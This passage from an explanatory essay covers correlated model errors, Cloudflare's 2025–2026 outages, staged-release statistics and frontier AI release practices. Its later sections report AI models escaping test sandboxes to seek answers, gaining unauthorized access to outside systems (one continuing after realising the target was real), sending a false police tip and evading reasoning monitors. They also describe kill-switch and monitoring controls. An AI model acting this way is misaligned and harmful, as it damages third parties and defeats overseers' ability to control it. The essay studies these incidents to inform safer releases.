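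The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard, and several students got them wrong in the same way without copying from one another. For example, more than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

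Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They had 23 models, run in five agent products, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

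Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. So redundancy protects well against one unusually bad component, even when it does little about the mistakes that most components share.

### How similar the models' errors are

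Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

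Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k models vote and the average correlation between their errors is φ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the number of effective votes is:

**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)**

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6.

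A majority vote can therefore do worse than its best member:

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the models' errors are disagreements with that majority. This objection applies less to the legal questions, where voting also failed.

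Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors by leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the open models made more mistakes in that test.

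The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of a set of hard questions, more than the average correlation would suggest, though this estimate rests on only six questions. When every model is wrong, no vote among them can produce the right answer.

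The models do get different questions right. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that always picking the right model out of 21 would cut errors by 54%, compared with using the single best model throughout. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but it is difficult to know which model's answer to trust.

### One update for every agent

Suppose the company with the message sorter runs all four of its components on one language model. Each component has its own narrow permissions, and the company can switch any of them off. If the provider replaces the model, all four components still change on the same day, as they would in a system that wasn't modular.

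If the new version is worse at reading dates, the lookup may find the wrong order, the refund may go to someone whose return period has ended, and the booking may be for the wrong week. The permissions still apply, but they do not stop the four components from failing together.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) is by Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but are giving their own views. They divide each agent's losses into those from its own errors and those from a shock that hits every agent on the shared model, such as a bad update. As the number of agents grows, the individual errors average out but the shared shock does not.

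Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1% chance per month of a fault that costs $1,000. The expected monthly cost is $10 per agent, whether the faults are independent or all come from the shared model. If they are independent, a company with many thousands of agents will lose close to $10 per agent every month. If they come from the shared model and affect every agent at once, the company loses nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $1,000 per agent in the other one. The average loss over the worst 5% of months is then $200 per agent (1% × $1,000 ÷ 5%), and adding agents does not reduce it.

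Nagaraj and Lee also examine dividing the agents into isolated groups. This limits a fault that starts in one agent and spreads, but it doesn't protect against an update that reaches every group at once. Their result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how large the shared part is in a real company.

If the provider lets customers choose a version, the company can easily move the sorter to the new model and leave refunds on the old one until it has seen how the sorter behaves. This staggers the upgrades, but only until the provider retires the old version. It does not protect against a weakness that both versions share.

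### What different models cost

Using different models gives stronger protection, but the company has to maintain prompts and tests for each one and may have to accept a weaker model for some of the work.

The gain in reliability from majority voting can be small. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference.

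The choice of models mattered more than having many of them. Groups drawn from the two models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible improvement. A company should therefore measure how much the models' failures overlap on its own tasks before paying for a second model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that the company should measure again after every update, since a new version may fail on different cases.

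Similar trade-offs apply to reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a different model found 58% of factual errors, while a fresh review by the original model found 48%. In code review, however, only 35.6% of the different model's complaints were correct, compared with 46.9% of the original's, and someone has to investigate the false alarms.

If the company's agents make 100 factual errors a month, a second model with these rates would catch ten more. At $50 per error, that would save $500 a month, enough to pay for many model calls but probably not for an engineer to maintain a second set of prompts and tests. If each error cost $5,000, the second model would save $50,000 a month, which would easily justify adding it.

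Some errors get past reviewers whichever model they use. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models review programs, some of which rested on false assumptions. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers saw only limited information about each request, so giving them more of it might help more than adding another model.

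*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two ways to approve payments, counting agents' votes and counting the independent sources behind those votes. Five agents that have read the same invoice count as one source, even if they run on different models. At the same level of safety, the best voting rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments and the source-counting rule blocked 0.9%.

Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that most would duplicate only the functions that could cause the most damage. For the company, that would mean refunds rather than message sorting. Before duplicating the refund function, it should add a few lines of ordinary code that compare each refund with what the customer paid, because a model update cannot change that code.

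## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 and the size of each release stage

A company that adds a separate check to its system also has to decide what the other components do when that check stops working. Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a fault in one narrow component disrupted much of the traffic on Cloudflare's network for about three hours.

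Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. Customers can use the score to block bots. The model reads a feature file, which lists the traits it uses to calculate the score. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to every machine on its network at once, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

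### How a feature file stopped the traffic

Cloudflare's (2025) postmortem, published the same day, traces the outage to a change in database permissions. Engineers wanted queries to run under each user's own account, so that one bad query would do less harm to others. This was a step towards least privilege, but it also made a second set of tables visible to the query that generated the feature file. The query did not specify which set to use, so it returned duplicate rows.

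The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had set aside memory for at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit. In the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that carries customers' traffic, the code that read the file could not handle the error and crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
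| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two dependent services to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger and concentrate on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file has reached the whole network, and most services recover |
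| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Engineers needed about 129 minutes to identify the file as the trigger and another 53 to replace it. The diagnosis was harder because they were cautiously updating the database one part at a time, so the file was good or bad depending on which part had run the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down.

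Cloudflare's engineers had released the database change in stages, but any updated part of the database could produce a file that was sent to the entire network. A staged release limits the damage only if the change affects no more than the part of the system that has received it.

### Why a narrow component had a wide blast radius

The bot detector's task was about as narrow as the message sorter's. It produced a score and could not delete records or change anyone's website. But the damage came from what other components did when it failed. The proxy dropped requests, although it could have delivered the pages without a score.

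Some customers still used the older version of the proxy, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors, while those who ignored the score noticed nothing. The damage from the same bad file varied widely depending on how the next component handled it.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two interfaces that could have contained the fault. The code that read the file could have fallen back on valid default settings, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed. Either measure would probably have kept customers from noticing the fault.

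Other products also relied on the proxy. One was Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so many customers could not log in to change their settings while their websites were down. The company's access controls also kept some of its staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Narrow permissions can therefore lengthen an outage if nobody has planned for emergencies.

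Whether a component should let traffic through when it fails depends on what it does. A component fails open if work continues without it and fails closed if work stops. A message sorter should fail open, by sending everything to a general queue that staff read. The check that compares refunds with payments should fail closed, since otherwise an attacker who crashed it could claim any refund. A bot detector is in between, because failing open lets in some attackers, but failing closed shuts out every visitor, which is usually worse.

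### Two more outages and the "Fail Small" programme

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and rolled it back automatically if something went wrong. But configuration changes, which alter the settings or data that the software uses, went everywhere within seconds. This difference caused a second outage before the company could remove it.

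On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers began enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released this change through the staged system. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off with an emergency switch that acted on the whole network at once. Nobody had used the switch on the type of rule that ran the tool before, and it triggered an old bug. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

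This time the bug was in the older version of the proxy, and the newer one was unaffected. Running both versions limited the damage in both outages, though Cloudflare was doing so only because it had not finished moving customers to the newer one.

The plan, called "Code Orange: Fail Small", aimed to release configuration changes in stages, as with software, make components fail less destructively, and give staff faster access in an emergency. A change made under the plan then caused another outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces it to a new automatic task that replaced a risky manual one. The task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Because of a mistake in the task's request, the database returned every customer-owned block, and the task started deleting them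 all.

The task removed about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have removed the rest in under three more hours. The damage was limited because the task worked through the blocks gradually, but no automatic check monitored the results. Customers or engineers could restore about 800 blocks fairly easily. For the other 300, the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and the last of these blocks came back more than four hours after the deletions stopped. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) pointed out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

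In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements of the network's health get worse. If a component receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good one, it fails open or closed, whichever would do less harm.

Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Free customers get updates first, and the most critical groups get them last and more slowly. In one week the company started more than 50 such releases of a single service. It also created backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026. This should shorten the next outage, though attackers could also try to use the backup access.

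Cloudflare says a file like the one in the November 2025 outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped it. This is plausible for faults that crash software, because errors rise immediately. Releasing to free customers first is less likely to reveal faults in features that mainly large customers use. For example, the December bug affected only websites with a particular set of security rules on the older proxy, so engineers would not have detected it in a first stage without such websites.

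### How likely a small stage is to reveal a fault

Suppose a fault occurs in each session with probability p, independently of other sessions. The chance that n sessions contain at least one occurrence is:

**chance of at least one occurrence = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For an AI product with 100 million sessions a day, a 1% stage contains a million sessions a day.

| Fault rate | Average occurrences in one day at 1% | Chance of at least one | Average occurrences per day after full release |
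|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

Running the new version at 1% for a day works very well for catching the first fault, but it will almost certainly miss the third, which will happen about ten times a day once everyone has the new version.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p per session, the company needs about 3 ÷ p sessions. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million sessions, that is 30 million sessions, which take 30 days if the release reaches 1% of sessions or three days if it reaches 10%. Either way, the fault occurs three times on average in those sessions. A larger stage therefore makes the fault likely to appear sooner, but hardly changes how many people it affects by then.

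A small stage helps more once the fault has appeared. If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 sessions and staff need six hours to notice it and stop the release, about 25 more sessions go wrong at the 1% stage, compared with 2,500 at full release.

Staff also have to recognise a fault when it occurs, which is harder with a wrong answer than with a crash because a wrong answer may look like any other. If users report only one in 100 wrong answers, the 100 occurrences in the first row produce one report on average, with a 37% chance of none.

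Many faults only make an existing problem more common. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer in 5 of every 10,000 sessions and the new one in 6. After a day at 1%, the new version would have given about 600 such answers, compared with 500 in an equally large group on the old version. Chance alone would typically create a gap of about 33, so a gap of 100 is unlikely to be chance alone. At 0.1%, the figures would be 60 and 50, and chance could easily explain the difference.

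The formula also assumes that the traffic in the stage resembles the rest. In August and September 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude models to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reported that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. According to Anthropic, it affected fewer than 4 requests in a million on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A trial on Vertex AI alone would have made the error look negligible.

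Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user who had been sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. A low average error rate can therefore hide repeated errors for a few people, and a company should count affected users as well as affected requests.

### Choosing the next stage from a harm budget

Companies often use a fixed schedule for staged releases. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach everyone. A fixed schedule gives a harmless correction the same first stage as a risky redesign.

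Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed calculating each stage from the results so far. The company first chooses a measure of harm, a budget for the total harm it will accept during the release, and a tolerance, meaning the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Give the new version to a random group of users and keep the others on the old one.
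2. Compare the groups to update the estimate of the new version's effect and the uncertainty about it.
3. Use the estimate to work out how much of the budget remains.
4. Choose the largest next group that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within the tolerance.

Harm here means the difference between what happened to people on the new version and what would have happened to them on the old one. Nobody can observe the second part, which is why the method needs a comparison group. The condition in the fourth step is:

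**P(harm so far + harm in the next stage > budget, given the results so far) ≤ tolerance for the next stage**

A company divides its overall risk tolerance among the release stages. If it accepts a 5% risk over ten equal stages, each stage can have a risk of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%.

A simplified version shows how the stage size follows from this:

**largest next stage ≈ budget left ÷ worst plausible harm per user**

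Suppose a company accepts at most 1,000 extra complaints. Before the release it knows little about the new version, and thinks it might cause as many as 0.05 extra complaints per user. With invented results, the second stage could look like this:

| | Estimated extra complaints so far | Budget left | Worst plausible harm per user | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 20,000 users |
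| Second stage, after good results | 100 | 900 | 0.009 | 100,000 users |
| Second stage, after bad results | 600 | 400 | 0.04 | 10,000 users |

Good results make the next stage larger mainly by reducing the uncertainty. The full method also accounts for chance differences between users and for uncertainty about the harm already done. If no group is small enough, the method stops giving people the new version. If the new version looks clearly better, the method moves to half of all users, where the comparison is most precise, and leaves the last step to the company.

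Li and colleagues tested the method in 5,000 simulated releases for each of several kinds of data. With a tolerance of 5%, the releases exceeded their budget about 1.2% of the time, even when the outcomes did not follow the bell curve the method assumes. The method failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because the estimate came from earlier, milder results.

They also used group averages from a six-stage release at LinkedIn and simulated the individual users for privacy reasons. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their stages without a stated budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the method produced when it held back part of the budget for later stages. A company could use this kind of comparison to find out how much risk it took in past releases.

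Holding back some of the budget also helps when developers improve the new version during the release. In the simulations where the new version's effect started out bad and became good, using less of the budget early allowed the release to expand faster later.

### Staged releases of prompts, models and agents

Li and colleagues did not study language models, and little work since then has applied such methods to them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) finds little formal work on staged model releases when the data are changing. The two versions are then compared on data that keep changing, and the new version may have learned from the data that caused the trouble.

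Practical advice usually gives a percentage of traffic and a waiting time. For a changed prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate rollback if measurements worsen. The chance that such a trial exposes a rare fault depends on how much traffic the product has. At 10,000 sessions a day, a trial on 5% of traffic for 24 hours covers 500 sessions and has a 39% chance of including at least one occurrence of a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 sessions. Using 10% of traffic for 48 hours covers 2,000 sessions and raises that chance to 86%. A small company may therefore learn more from rerunning saved cases than from a live trial.

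*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a release step that doesn't expose users to the new version. After testing that version on a fixed set of prompts, developers send it copies of live requests, known as shadow traffic, and record its answers without showing them to users. The new version serves a small share of real traffic only after this step. The procedure applies to new weights and to new hardware or software for running the model. Shadow traffic uses extra computing power and cannot show how users would react. An agent's actions are also harder to test this way, since an agent handling a copied request must not issue a second refund.

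For agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines stages with narrow permissions. A modified agent first has to pass offline tests. It then handles a limited share of requests, and the company can also restrict its tools, the number of tool calls and the data it may use. For an agent that only reads and summarises, limiting the share of requests may be enough. If the agent changes again during the trial, the new version normally has to start over, because the evidence collected so far came from the previous version.

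The same proposal calls for a stop condition and for someone with the authority to stop the trial. The condition is hard to choose because a sensitive test can stop good updates too. Suppose a company compares the two versions on each hour's new data and stops the trial whenever a test with a 5% false alarm rate shows a difference. Over 24 hours, a good update has a 71% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁴). A stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but takes longer to catch a real fault. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released one set of services 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, but doesn't say how many of the reversals were false alarms.

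Frequent updates also raise the risk that a harmful one passes its trial. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers an AI analyst that a language model keeps revising, and divides one limit on the total chance of error among all the updates. Split evenly over 20 harmful updates, a 5% limit would leave each a 0.25% chance of passing. Such a strict test needs more evidence, so good updates take longer to reach users.

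### What a small first stage misses

A release stage of any size can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, as with the flattery in OpenAI's A/B test. People can also measure too early to catch a problem. For example, the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning appeared only when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

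Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (waits before a release continues) for changes that might make the model less capable. Each wait has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Six hours may be enough to reveal a crash, but if a tutoring system gives students answers they don't understand, the damage may not show until the exam.

Staged release works poorly against rare, severe faults because seeing even one is so expensive. If a fault occurs 1 time in 10 million and costs $1 million each time, a one-day trial at 1% will usually show nothing, and after full release the product will lose about $10 million a day. Extending the trial until the fault appears costs at least $1 million. If a company can imagine such a fault, such as an agent wiping a customer's database, it should remove the permission that makes the fault possible before any user gets the new version.

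Some effects depend on how many people have the new version. Li and colleagues assume that one person's version does not affect another's results, but sometimes it does. Suppose a new booking agent claims places in gym classes faster than the old one. When only 1% of users have it, they get nearly every place they want at the expense of people on the old version, so the comparison makes the agent look excellent. Once everyone has it, the advantage disappears because there are no more places than before. A small stage can also miss problems that appear only under heavy load. After Cloudflare restored the feature file in November 2025, so many customers tried to log in at once that the login system slowed down again for about 50 minutes.

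Finding a fault quickly doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If a new refund agent wrongly pays out $200 in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a company with 100 million sessions a day loses $20,000 in a day at a 1% stage, compared with $2 million at full release. The company could hold each of the new version's refunds for a day before paying it, so that a rollback could still cancel most of the bad ones, but customers in the trial would wait a day longer for their money.

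## Release stages for the most capable models in 2026

Cloudflare's release stages limit how many customers a faulty version can reach. An AI agent can also harm organisations that have never used it, even before its release, so OpenAI now starts its stages during training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI offers it to outsiders. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review of the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

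OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. A safety case for a training run might explain what the model can access, how staff would notice an escape and who could stop it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes matching their rigour as an aspiration, because new levels of AI capability bring new complexity.

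In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Jackson approved of the cancellation but objected that a private company had made the decision alone. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These organisations can publish problems that OpenAI would rather not discuss. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership approves or rejects safety recommendations,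 with oversight from a board committee.

### Damage before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July and notified Hugging Face. Restricting who could use the models did not protect Hugging Face, because it was not using them.

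*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The false statement made the problem worse, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

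In the most serious incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published software that ran on 15 outside systems before the website distributing it removed it about an hour later. Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and customer data stayed out of reach because the tests ran on separate infrastructure. This separation did not protect outside organisations, which also could not rely on the models to stop. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising the same thing.

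Since 2025, OpenAI's rules had required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August, after the Hugging Face incident, that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. A rule that takes effect only when a developer recognises a dangerous capability can therefore take effect too late.

After the incident OpenAI removed many routes to the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. Its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed it in October without internet access. It now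 has its strongest models continually try to break out, to find weaknesses first.

These protections delay research and use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause in part of the company's training and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

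### A central halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI can also stop a research job centrally. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works as follows:

1. A new research job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
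4. If a person or monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The job's code may keep running, but it cannot get more output from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because there are few of them and they work alike, whereas research code changes often and is written by many teams. The system fails closed, so the engines refuse every request if Control Room breaks down. Such a breakdown could interrupt research across the company, but failing open would leave staff unable to stop a dangerous job.

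The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the model could continue for just over an hour. The final 35 seconds would be about 1% of that delay, so faster alerts and reviews would shorten it much more than a faster halt.

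OpenAI wants its monitors to stop the most serious activity automatically. This would save time, but false alarms would interrupt harmless work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system. Monitoring may also be getting harder. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

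### A false police tip found after 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe incidents. Claude models submitted real forms, got around data access limits and ran commands on an outside server, among other things. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later.

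The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. If it had reached them, switching off the model would not have corrected the false information, and the police would have needed a prompt warning from Anthropic. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the police heard from the company only in October and called the delay unacceptable.

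Anthropic took even longer to find some of the cybersecurity incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one from January that the company's first search missed.

| What Claude did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access missed by the first search | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
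| Earliest unauthorized access found by the first search | April 2026 | July 2026 | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found no further incidents as severe as the four cases of unauthorized access. Such a search can reveal damage only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

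Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so strict release stages for only the most capable models would not have prevented the false tip. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

Seven years earlier, OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 to limit misuse. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions of the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared that people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

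Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI's stages limited the model's ability rather than the number of users. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on misuse and on ways to detect machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but releasing the smaller versions could not reveal misuse that only the largest made practical.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making the work harder for other researchers to check. The delay could also be effective only while nobody else had built a similar model. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two graduate students published their own version of about the same size.

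### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access but did not offer the model commercially. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) without a commercial release.

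Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme of the same name as a head start for defenders of important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

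By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, about 200 per organisation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, because attackers could reach the model through a partner with poor security.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners find 5,000 flaws a month but can repair only 1,000. After nine months they would have a backlog of 36,000. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would add to the backlog without making anyone safer. The partners would gain more from help with repairs, and many now use Mythos Preview to write fixes.

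Time is limited. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. Two hundred members are a tiny share of that number, but many maintain software that others use, so one repair can protect many organisations.

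The restriction also lets Anthropic decide who can prepare first. Jackson's objection to OpenAI's decision applies here too, because a hospital outside the programme may face the same attackers as one inside it.

Anthropic has since kept Mythos for vetted organisations and offered the public Fable, the version with blocks, which lets many more people use the model for ordinary work. But preventing misuse of Fable depends on the blocks, and Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release abilities like those of Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

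### Choosing who gets a model first

A suitable first group depends on what the developer wants the stage to achieve.

| Aim | Suitable first users | Reason to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | A sample of ordinary users, with limited permissions | Enough varied use without a serious fault |
| Limiting misuse | People with a legitimate need and good security | Safeguards that withstand determined attackers |
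| Giving defenders time | Organisations that maintain widely used software | Repairs that users have installed |

Project Glasswing was a good way to find flaws in other companies' software, but it was poorly suited to testing how Mythos Preview would behave with ordinary users, because security teams rarely ask it for help with things like divorce papers or children's homework. A developer that wants to limit misuse and also find faults that affect ordinary users therefore needs two different trials. Anthropic could, for example, give a random group of the public a version with strict cybersecurity blocks while security teams use the unrestricted version.

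The aims can also conflict over timing. Waiting longer gives defenders more time to install repairs, but it also leaves organisations outside the programme without the tool. If a rival releases a similar model, the developer loses much of the reason for waiting, even if defenders still have many repairs left to install.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

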